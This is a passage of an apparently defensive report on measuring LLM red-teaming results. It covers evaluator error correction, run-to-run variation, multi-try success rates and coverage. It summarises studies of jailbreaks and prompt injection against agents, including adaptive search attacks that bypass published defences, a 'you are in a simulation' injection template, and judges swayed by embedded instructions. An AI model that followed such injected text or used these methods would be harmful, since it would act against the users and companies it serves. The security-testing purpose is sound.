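| Package hallucination (invented software packages) | 90% | 80–96% |
| Leak replay (repetition of training text) | 88% | 57–79% |
| Topic (engagement with controversial subjects) | 51% | 59–63% |

The 2% accuracy suggests that the default evaluator and the reference used opposite definitions of success, rather than that either made careless errors. Random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set, and reversing verdicts that are wrong 98% of the time would make them right 98% of the time. Whatever the cause, a buyer who read garak's rate for that category would have learned almost nothing about what the reference counted as success.

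Model-based judges work best for attacks such as malware generation, which can succeed in more wordings and programming languages than any list of strings can cover. Rules also misclassify some responses because they match words without regard to context. In one case that Brokman and colleagues collected, a jailbroken target wrote that it was willing to produce unethical content, and a Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal.

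On leak replay, by contrast, string matching agreed with the reference on 88% of answers, more than any of the models did. This is probably because success here depends on whether the answer contains particular words. A rule can check the answer against the original passage, while a model that sees only the prompt and the answer has to guess whether a fluent sentence is quoted or invented. For the same reason, a plain search suits the company assistant wherever the tester knows the secret in advance. For example, a tester who plants a made-up salary figure in a document can search every answer for that figure. The search will miss the figure if the assistant spells it out in words, but it will rarely flag an answer that doesn't leak it.

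No evaluator did well on the Topic category. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every evaluator scores low, the attack's success criterion may be ambiguous, and the test may need to be rewritten or removed. This is sensible, because if a company can't decide whether a polite discussion of a controversial subject breaks its policy, an evaluator can't determine that either.

Model-based evaluators can be influenced by the text they are judging, a weakness that rules mostly lack. An answer can contain instructions that the evaluator follows, just as the company assistant follows the line in the invoice. Tone can also influence evaluators. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Montreal, describes earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Errors can also arise when several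 models interact. In one case, the requirements that Giskard generated for a target included a way for users to report problems. When the target rightly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, the evaluator counted the refusal as a failure because it mentioned no reporting mechanism.

### How good the reference was

All of these accuracies measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which served as the reference. *When Scanners Lie* checked GPT-5.2 against 200 answers that the paper's first author labelled by hand, and it matched 186 of the labels (93%). Ten of its 14 errors were false positives, mostly in the encoding category and the category that tests for terminal control codes.

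That check is good enough for the overall result. If the reference is wrong on 7% of answers, an evaluator's true accuracy can differ from its measured accuracy by at most 7 points. Even if every error had favoured Grok-4.1 and hurt the defaults, Grok-4.1 would still lead by about 82% to 79%. The 7% is itself an estimate from a sample of 200 answers, so it could be off by a few points either way. The figures for single categories are much less reliable, because the 200 answers average only eight for each of the 25 categories and one person labelled them all. The leak-replay result is one example, since GPT-5.2 had no more access to the original passages than the other models had.

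If language models share blind spots, a model-based evaluator will agree with a model-based reference even where both are wrong, and its measured accuracy will be too high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good evidence that language models do share blind spots. The study attacked four open-weight models in five ways with 100 harmful requests and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers. It then tested four evaluator models built or adapted for safety work. The test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would score 50%. On plain, undisguised requests, one evaluator's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model had written the answers. Changing the threshold for counting an attack as successful did not help much.

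Agreement between the evaluators did not make their verdicts reliable either. On several kinds of request, all four gave nearly the same verdicts and were consistently wrong. On the hardest answers, the study found that when three evaluators were wrong, the fourth was right far less often than chance would predict. A scanner with a panel of judges may therefore offer less protection against wrong verdicts than the number of judges suggests.

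These results seem to conflict with the 89% in the Fujitsu study because the two measured different things. The Munich and Montreal team sent an answer to human labellers only if another automatic judge had already flagged it as harmful, since labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. The labellers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful. Filtering the answers this way removed most of the plain refusals, which evaluators get right in an ordinary scan, and kept the answers that the first judge had wrongly flagged. The evaluators were also older and smaller than Grok-4.1. So "coin flip" is too harsh a description of how a current model labels all the answers in a scan, but it may be fair for the doubtful answers among those it flags, which end up in the report.

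The same study found that false positives can change how attacks rank against each other. One method sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. On one model, this method ranked as the strongest attack before the researchers corrected for false positives and the weakest afterward. Each additional answer gives the judge another chance to wrongly score one as harmful, and a single such mistake is enough for the attack to count as a success.

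### From the reported rate to the true one

A buyer who knows an evaluator's error rates can correct for them. Let $a$ be the true probability that an attack succeeds by the company's own criterion. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator flags as successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags as successful.

Out of 100 answers, $100a$ are real successes, and the evaluator flags a share TPR of them. The other $100(1-a)$ are failed attacks, and it flags a share FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 100 gives the rate that the scanner will report on average:

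$$p = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a comparison between two systems can mislead. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first system, which gives a score of 0.60, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, which gives a score of 0.46. A buyer who saw only the scores would pick the second system, even though it is no safer than the first.

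Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study in which both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook a particular way that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered safely for a harmful response, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' errors also depend on the type of attack. Attacks that add strings of gibberish to a prompt may confuse the target into rambling, which some judges count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method.

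Solving the equation for $a$ gives the correction:

$$a = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose a scanner reports that 30% of its attacks on the company assistant succeeded, and that its evaluator has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. Then

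$$a = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} \approx 0.14$$

so the true rate is about 14%, less than half of the reported one. Counting the answers shows why. Of 1,000 attacks, about 143 succeeded, and the evaluator caught 129 of them. The remaining 857 failed, and it flagged 171 of those by mistake. That makes 300 flags, of which more than half are false alarms. An evaluator that looks respectable on paper can do this because failed attacks usually outnumber successful ones by a wide margin, which gives it far more opportunities for false positives than for false negatives.

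With these error rates, the evaluator would report a 20% attack success rate for an assistant that resisted every attack. It overstates the rate when fewer than two-thirds of attacks succeed and understates it when more than two-thirds do. If a scan reported 15%, the formula would give a negative number, meaning that either the sample was unlucky or the error rates were wrong.

The only good way to estimate the error rates is from a set of answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that this adds. If the company labelled 100 successful and 100 failed attacks to estimate the rates in the example, and the scan had 1,000 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 2% to 24%. Running more attacks would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled answers, especially the failed attacks. Extra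 labelling should therefore go to failed attacks, at least when the true rate is low.

The correction has two limits. First, if TPR and FPR are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero and the interval becomes useless. The evaluators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have this problem, and no statistical method can fix verdicts that are nearly random. Second, the evaluator must make each of its two kinds of error at the same rate in the labelled set as in the scan. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased under some other differences between the two, such as successes being more common in one. But error rates vary with the attack and the target, so a TPR measured on English jailbreaks of GPT-4o is a poor guide to the TPR on German questions about payslips put to the company assistant.

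A better evaluator reduces errors in deciding whether an attack has succeeded, but does not eliminate them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that LLM judges still make errors after researchers optimise their instructions or fine-tune them to match human labels.

### What to require of the evaluator

The first requirement is that a scanner publish its evaluators' error rates for each attack category. A single accuracy figure for the whole product is of little use, because the accuracy of garak's default evaluators ranged from 2% to 100% in the Fujitsu study. Accuracy is also misleading when few attacks succeed, as Microsoft warns in PyRIT's documentation. If 5% of attacks succeed, an evaluator that never reports a success is 95% accurate.

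Two of the open-source tools, garak and PyRIT, check their automated scoring against labelled answers. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes scores for each detector and includes a sample file listing 38 detectors evaluated in January 2026. Some of the labels come from models, and not every detector has a score. PyRIT compares its evaluators with human labels. Microsoft's *pyrit.score.ObjectiveScorerMetrics* treats the human raters' majority vote as the correct answer and records the number of raters and answers, which lets a buyer judge how reliable the figures are.

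garak ranks its detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (another name for the TPR). Neither F1 nor precision can be used as an error rate in the correction, because both depend on how many attacks succeeded in the benchmark. On a benchmark with equal numbers of successes and failures, the evaluator from the worked example would have an F1 of about 0.86. garak rates anything above 0.8 as excellent, yet this evaluator turned a 14% success rate into 30%. The useful fields in garak's file are the recall for hits, which is the TPR, and the recall for passes, which is one minus the FPR.

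Confidence intervals call for the same caution. By default, garak prints an interval beside its success rates. Where garak has measured a detector's errors, the interval allows for them. Otherwise, garak assumes the detector is perfect, and the interval may be narrow only because the scan was large.

The second requirement is that the buyer can replace the evaluator for each category, because no single type is best for every category. A closed platform with one built-in judge does not meet this requirement, however good the judge is on average. Microsoft (2026) describes how PyRIT users can wrap their own evaluator, run it on Microsoft's human-labelled data and compare the result with other configurations. A company should make this comparison before it relies on a replacement. It should also check where the evaluator runs, since using a hosted model means sending the assistant's answers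 to an outside firm.

The third requirement is that the tool store raw answers, and this is the one to insist on if a vendor will agree to only one. With the prompts and complete answers, a company can apply a new evaluator to last year's scan, or correct an attack success rate when better estimates of the evaluator's error rates appear. If the tool kept only the labels, the company would have to run the attacks again, possibly against a target that has since changed.

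The company can then repeat the Fujitsu diagnosis on its own assistant. It runs a second evaluator over the stored answers and calculates $D$ for each category. Two people who know the policy then label a sample, starting with the categories where the evaluators disagree most. The sample should include answers that neither evaluator flagged, because without them the company can estimate how many alarms are false but not how many successful attacks the scanner missed.

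## What a success rate means when answers vary from run to run

Even with a perfect evaluator, a scanner would report different success rates on different days because the target can answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester who sends the same 100 attacks to the company assistant on Monday and Tuesday might count 12 successes the first day and 7 the second. Whether that difference is meaningful depends on where the variation comes from, what the scanner counted and how many tries it made.

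### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the serving software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. Larsen sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because the models' training left it unclear whether to refuse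 them.

Between 5% and 12% of the requests changed label even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random draws. Some of this was noise from the judge, but the answers can also differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

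Serving software processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its fastest routines add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, so other users' traffic affects the rounding in the calculations behind a tester's answer. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. The lab asked one large model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

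Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted this approach, but it can still slow serving considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed a repeatable answer could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why operators mostly keep the mode for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that controls the shape of each batch and reached 15% to 324% more throughput. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found a cause of variation other than batching. Even when requests were sent strictly one at a time, answers could change if the server reused stored work from an earlier request.

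Changing how requests are batched rarely changes whether a model refuses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answers from three small models under different batch conditions at temperature 0. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety labels changed. A reviewer read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. This suggests that much of the instability Larsen found at temperature 0 came from the judge, although the two studies used different models and counted changes differently. In a rerun of 55 suspect cases, ordinary vLLM reproduced 22 of the changes and its batch-invariant mode reproduced none.

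Unannounced changes to a hosted model are more serious, because repeating the test does not average them out. The host can replace the serving software, store the weights at lower precision, adjust a filter or swap in a different model under the same name. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

A fixed random seed makes the software repeat the same random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the seed controls sampling but not numerical effects or how the server groups requests. Those effects also matter above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they mainly change token probabilities that lie between 0.2 and 0.8, where no token is nearly certain to be chosen.

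### Three quantities with one name

Tools and papers use "attack success rate" for at least three quantities:

- the one-try rate, which is the share of goals that a single attempt achieves
- the K-try rate, which is the share of goals that at least one of K attempts achieves
- the share of all attempts that succeed

In the earlier garak example, 12% of attempts were hits and the five-try rate was 20%. If three of the 20 prompts got a hit on the first answer, the one-try rate was 15%.

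If every goal gets the same number of attempts, the share of attempts that succeed estimates the one-try success rate, with less noise than a single attempt per goal. This no longer holds when an adaptive attack stops working on a goal after its first success. Suppose such an attack has ten goals and a limit of ten attempts on each. It succeeds on the first attempt for five goals and fails every attempt on the other five. A report could correctly give its success rate as 9% of attempts (5 of 55) or 50% of goals (5 of 10).

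The K-try rate grows quickly with K. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. The chance that $K$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For a 1% chance per try and 100 tries, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
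| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

The right K depends on how easily the attacker can try again. An employee who attacks the company assistant through the chat page may lose access after a dozen refusals. A supplier who sends a poisoned invoice gets another try, without doing anything more, whenever someone asks the assistant to summarise it. The formula also applies to false positives. If an evaluator wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, a useless attack will appear to achieve 63% of its goals after 100 tries at each.

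### Repetition that looks like a better attack

Published comparisons have mixed success rates for a single try with success rates for the best of many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, and 0.31 for GCG, an established attack. The new method drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. GCG got a single answer per goal. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

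Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 answers under each setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for those prompts.

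They also tested repetition alone as an attack. They sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different evaluators, so the 5-point gap means little. Many of the 160 requests were also fairly harmless, which probably inflates both figures. These models are now outdated, but repeated tries can raise the success rate on any target whose answers vary. A vendor that advertises a sophisticated attack should show that the attack succeeds more often than sending the undisguised request the same number of times.

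### When some goals are much easier than others

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the chance varies widely between real goals. Two assistants could each have a one-try success rate of 1% over 100 goals. If every goal on the first assistant has a 1% chance, an attacker who tries each goal 100 times will achieve about 63 of them. If one goal on the second always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the attacker will achieve only one, no matter how many tries they make.

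In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with five malicious tasks hidden in its data. The attacks' average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%, so some of the tasks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately, particularly since sending a harmless e-mail does far less damage than stealing a user's files.

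A natural remedy is to measure a rate for each goal, apply the formula to each and average the results. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that this underestimates long campaigns. A goal with a 0.3% chance per try will probably show no success in 100 tries, so the method treats it as impossible, although it has a 95% chance of falling within 1,000. Their own method fits a curve, the Beta distribution, to the spread of chances across goals and extrapolates from it:

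$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $R_n$ is the measured rate of at least one success in $n$ tries, $R_N$ is the predicted rate for a larger number $N$, and $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve. If attacks achieve half the goals within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the method predicts that they will achieve about 80% within 1,000. Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two targets and two evaluators. Its predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

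The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on the first try, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random method had succeeded on 93% of the attack goals and the trained model on 75%.

Such forecasts depend on the fitted curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a similar method to another attack and found that it succeeded on nearly every try for some goals but never in 100 tries for many others. No single Beta curve fitted that pattern. A buyer should treat a predicted 1,000-try rate as an estimate, and run all 1,000 tries for the few goals that would do the most harm.

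### How many tries a scan needs

Suppose that a scan of the company assistant makes 300 independent tries and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of 300 failures to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The scan therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 1%. When no try succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives this limit approximately. At a 1% rate, an attacker with 100 tries would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the clean scan offers limited reassurance. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance, the company would need about 5,800 tries without a success.

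Some software reports an interval from 0% to 0% when no attempt succeeds. It uses the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed results, so if all the results are failures, every sample contains only failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* notes this problem and gives an exact upper bound of 3.6% for one such result.

Comparing two releases takes more tries. Suppose the old version of the assistant has a success rate of 5%, and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new one has 10%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of tries on each version is

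$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 435$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average, 7.5%. With only 100 tries on each version, the company would notice the doubling about a quarter of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 8,000 tries on each.

These calculations treat the tries as independent. Five answers to each of 87 prompts make 435 tries, but if most prompts nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, the extra answers add little information about other attacks of the same kind. Adding prompts helps more than adding repeats if the company wants to draw conclusions about attacks in general. If it only wants to know whether two versions differ on one fixed list of prompts, repeats work well and 435 tries are enough.

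Larsen recommends one try per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when results from several temperatures are pooled. Those numbers are meant to recover the label that a model gives most often, but a security tester also cares about rare labels. A prompt that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 counts as refused, yet an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

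### When one success is enough

A penetration tester can show that a server is vulnerable by breaking into it once, without measuring a success rate. The same is true of some security testing of language models. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", a way of finding examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is.

One successful attack is enough evidence when the company would act on it at any success rate. If the company assistant forwards ten messages to an outsider even once, its permissions allow this, and the company can require approval for outgoing mail. If the assistant discloses a password once, that is reason enough to change it. Someone should read the transcript before the company acts, in case the evaluator wrongly counted the attack as a success.

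One failed attempt can't show that a repair worked. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, the company rewords the system prompt, and the next attempt fails. That attempt would have failed 90% of the time without the change. The company needs 29 failures in a row before it can say with 95% confidence that the success rate has fallen below 10%.

An example of a successful attack also doesn't help a company choose between models that all fail sometimes. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant.

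### Repeats, logs and release gates

A scanner should let the buyer set the number of repeats and should show that number beside every result, along with an interval and a label identifying which rate it is. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a rate from one session may not be reproducible in an audit, and suggest using the results of successive runs as the benchmark. The repeats should use the same temperature and serving setup that employees get, because a scan at temperature 0 gives tidier results but tests a version of the assistant that employees don't use.

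The company should pin the weights, system prompt, filters, serving software and hardware type where it can. With a rented model, it should request a dated version where the host offers one, and regularly rerun a small fixed set of attacks. If the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, and the company has changed nothing, the host has probably changed something.

Logs should record enough to replay an attack: the prompts, complete answers, sampling settings, seed, retrieved passages, each tool request with its result, and the time. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments partly because existing logs lacked the detail needed to recalculate success rates. A company that runs its own model can add a batch-invariant mode to reproduce a failure exactly. If the company rents the model, the log may be the only evidence that the failure occurred.

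A release gate is a rule that stops a new version from going live if it fails a test. A gate that blocks any release with a higher measured success rate than the last would block nearly half of all releases that changed nothing. Suppose the old version gave 22 successes in 435 tries and the new one gives 30 in the same number. The difference is not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. If the new version gave 40 successes, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time, and the gate should block the release.

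But the result with 30 successes doesn't prove that the new version is as safe as the old one, because the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 5. For serious attacks, the company should decide in advance how large a rise it would tolerate, and release the new version only if the whole interval lies below that limit. If it would tolerate a rise of 3 points, it has to run more tries before it can release this version.

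A gate that tests many attack categories separately also needs a stricter threshold. With 25 independent categories and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, an unchanged assistant has a 72% chance of failing at least one test. Dividing the 5% by 25, to 0.2% per category, brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but each category then needs more tries to detect the same rise.

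## What coverage means when possible attacks cannot be listed

Sending an attack repeatedly measures how often it works, but not whether attacks the scanner never sent would work. Testers of conventional software can measure how much they have left out by using code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. If the tests run 8,200 of 10,000 lines, coverage is 82%, and the tester can list the other 1,800.

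Code coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests run, as a percentage of a known total. Even full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a line that divides by a number works until the number is zero. For a language model the percentage is almost meaningless, because a single greeting runs nearly all the code that computes an answer. The prompts themselves are too numerous to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can sort the rest into groups that the model is sure to treat alike, the way testers can group inputs that take the same path through an ordinary program.

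Nobody can list every possible attack on a language model, so a coverage percentage is always a share of a list that somebody wrote. A vendor that claims full coverage of the OWASP Top 10 may have only one weak test for each entry.

### How a system's features widen the space

Each language, input format or action a model supports multiplies the possible attacks. Srivastava and colleagues describe JailBench, a set of Chinese-language tests that exposed weaknesses English-centred tests had missed. A model that accepts images or audio can also receive instructions in a picture or recording, which a text filter won't detect.

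In a long conversation, an attacker can open with harmless questions and escalate. If each turn could use any of 20 techniques, five turns would allow 3.2 million sequences for a single goal. An assistant with memory may save a planted sentence today and act on it next week. When several agents work together, one that reads a poisoned document may pass the instruction hidden in it to another that never saw the document.

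Retrieved documents and tools add entry points for attacks, and results from one entry point don't reliably predict results from another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by putting the same malicious text in two places: the result a tool returned and the description of the tool given to the model. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool results and 74.6% through tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the pattern was reversed, at 54.9% through tool results and 6.8% through tool descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the safer model at one entry point was the more vulnerable at the other, so a buyer who tested only one could easily have picked the wrong model for the other.

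Testing only tool results understated a model's worse rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4, and two models accounted for much of the difference. Testing only tool results is less risky for a company that writes all its own tool descriptions than for one that connects its assistant to tools from outside suppliers.

### The price of a million calls

Suppose the company wants to test its assistant for 50 forbidden outcomes, using 20 attack techniques in 10 languages through 5 entry points. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 50,000 combinations. With 20 repeats of each, the scan needs a million calls.

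In the garak scan priced earlier, the target's answers cost a little under $15. With 25 categories of about 100 prompts each, that is roughly 0.6 cents per answer, so a million answers would cost about $6,000. A model-based evaluator would add about $2,000 at the same study's rate. A large company could afford this once, though perhaps not at every release. Checking the results would be harder. If the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks, the scan would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and one person spending a minute on each would need a month to check them.

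Testing agents costs more. A run in which the assistant reads a file, looks up a colleague and sends a message may take ten model calls, each with a longer input than the last, which would raise the cost from $6,000 to at least $60,000. An adaptive attack chooses its own techniques, so the company needs to run it on only 2,500 combinations of goal, language and entry point. But with up to 800 tries on each, that could still mean two million runs, and the company would also have to pay for the model that writes the attacks.

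Testers therefore have to test only some of the combinations. Pairwise testing, a method from conventional software, picks combinations so that every pair of values appears together at least once. In this example, 1,000 combinations are enough to pair every goal with every technique, every technique with every language, and so on. With 20 repeats, the target's answers would cost about $120. But the scan would try only 2% of the combinations and could miss an attack that needs a particular technique, language and entry point together.

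Many scanners prune during the run instead. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacker model writes several versions of an attack. The program discards the off-topic ones, sends the rest, and develops those that an evaluator scores highest. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts TAP for agents. Earlier results can also guide the choice of entry point. Sakib and colleagues used results from three kinds of office work to predict a model's weaker entry point in a fourth, and were right 77% of the time. Each of these methods skips combinations based on a guess about where attacks will succeed, so a scanner should list what it skipped.

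### Fixed lists against attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks can miss nearly everything that an adaptive attack finds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists or generic automated attacks.

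To test prompt injection defences on agents, the team used an automated search. One model proposed new versions of an injection, a second model scored how close each had come to working, and the program kept the most promising for the next round. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The table compares it with the standard fixed attack from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks introduced earlier. The search rates are shares of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

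| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed / search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter model | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter model | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% |
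| PIGuard | Filter model | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search succeeded against the same model in about half to four-fifths of the scenarios.

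The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Against two jailbreak defences, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score as the reward) succeeded on 98% and 100% of harmful requests. The same kind of attack bypassed StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case the team tested.

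Part of the gap comes from repetition. The fixed attack was a single template, while the search kept trying until an attack worked or it ran out of queries. The typical successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The team also gave the search the filters' confidence scores, which an outside attacker might not see. The search's success rates are therefore too high to predict how often a casual attacker would succeed, but they are reasonable for judging a defence, because a determined attacker can also try many times and may have a copy of the filter to practise on.

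### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both the participants and the automated search attacked 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

This compares a crowd with one run of one program. Hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario, each starting afresh, while the search had no restarts. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search. A company that hires one good tester shouldn't expect to match the crowd's 100%.

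The public competition that CAISI helped analyse, described earlier, gives some idea of how many attacks remain undiscovered. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts. If participants had been running out of attacks, growth would have slowed. The evidence is limited because the count removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as new. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

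Attacks that broke the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the sampled attacks that worked on the weakest open-weight model, Qwen3 VL, succeeded on Opus. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

By late 2026, the advantage of human attackers looked less certain. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in the Google DeepMind paper *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from the competition, which were written for other models, now work less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They suggest that human red teaming may be close to its limit. But the replayed attacks are another fixed list, so the result doesn't show that a skilled person working on the new models today would fail.

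Kurakin and colleagues then attacked several models with teams of agents that shared notes and saw each other's best attempts. The agents found injections that worked even on models that had seemed robust, and stronger attacker models did markedly better. The Gemini models ran without their external filters, and the goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring booking. The results therefore show that the models still follow injected instructions, but not how often they would do something plainly dangerous.

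### What testing an agent adds

A test of an agent needs a realistic place to plant text that the agent's tools will return. For the company assistant, this could be a supplier invoice, an incoming e-mail or any wiki page that outsiders can edit.

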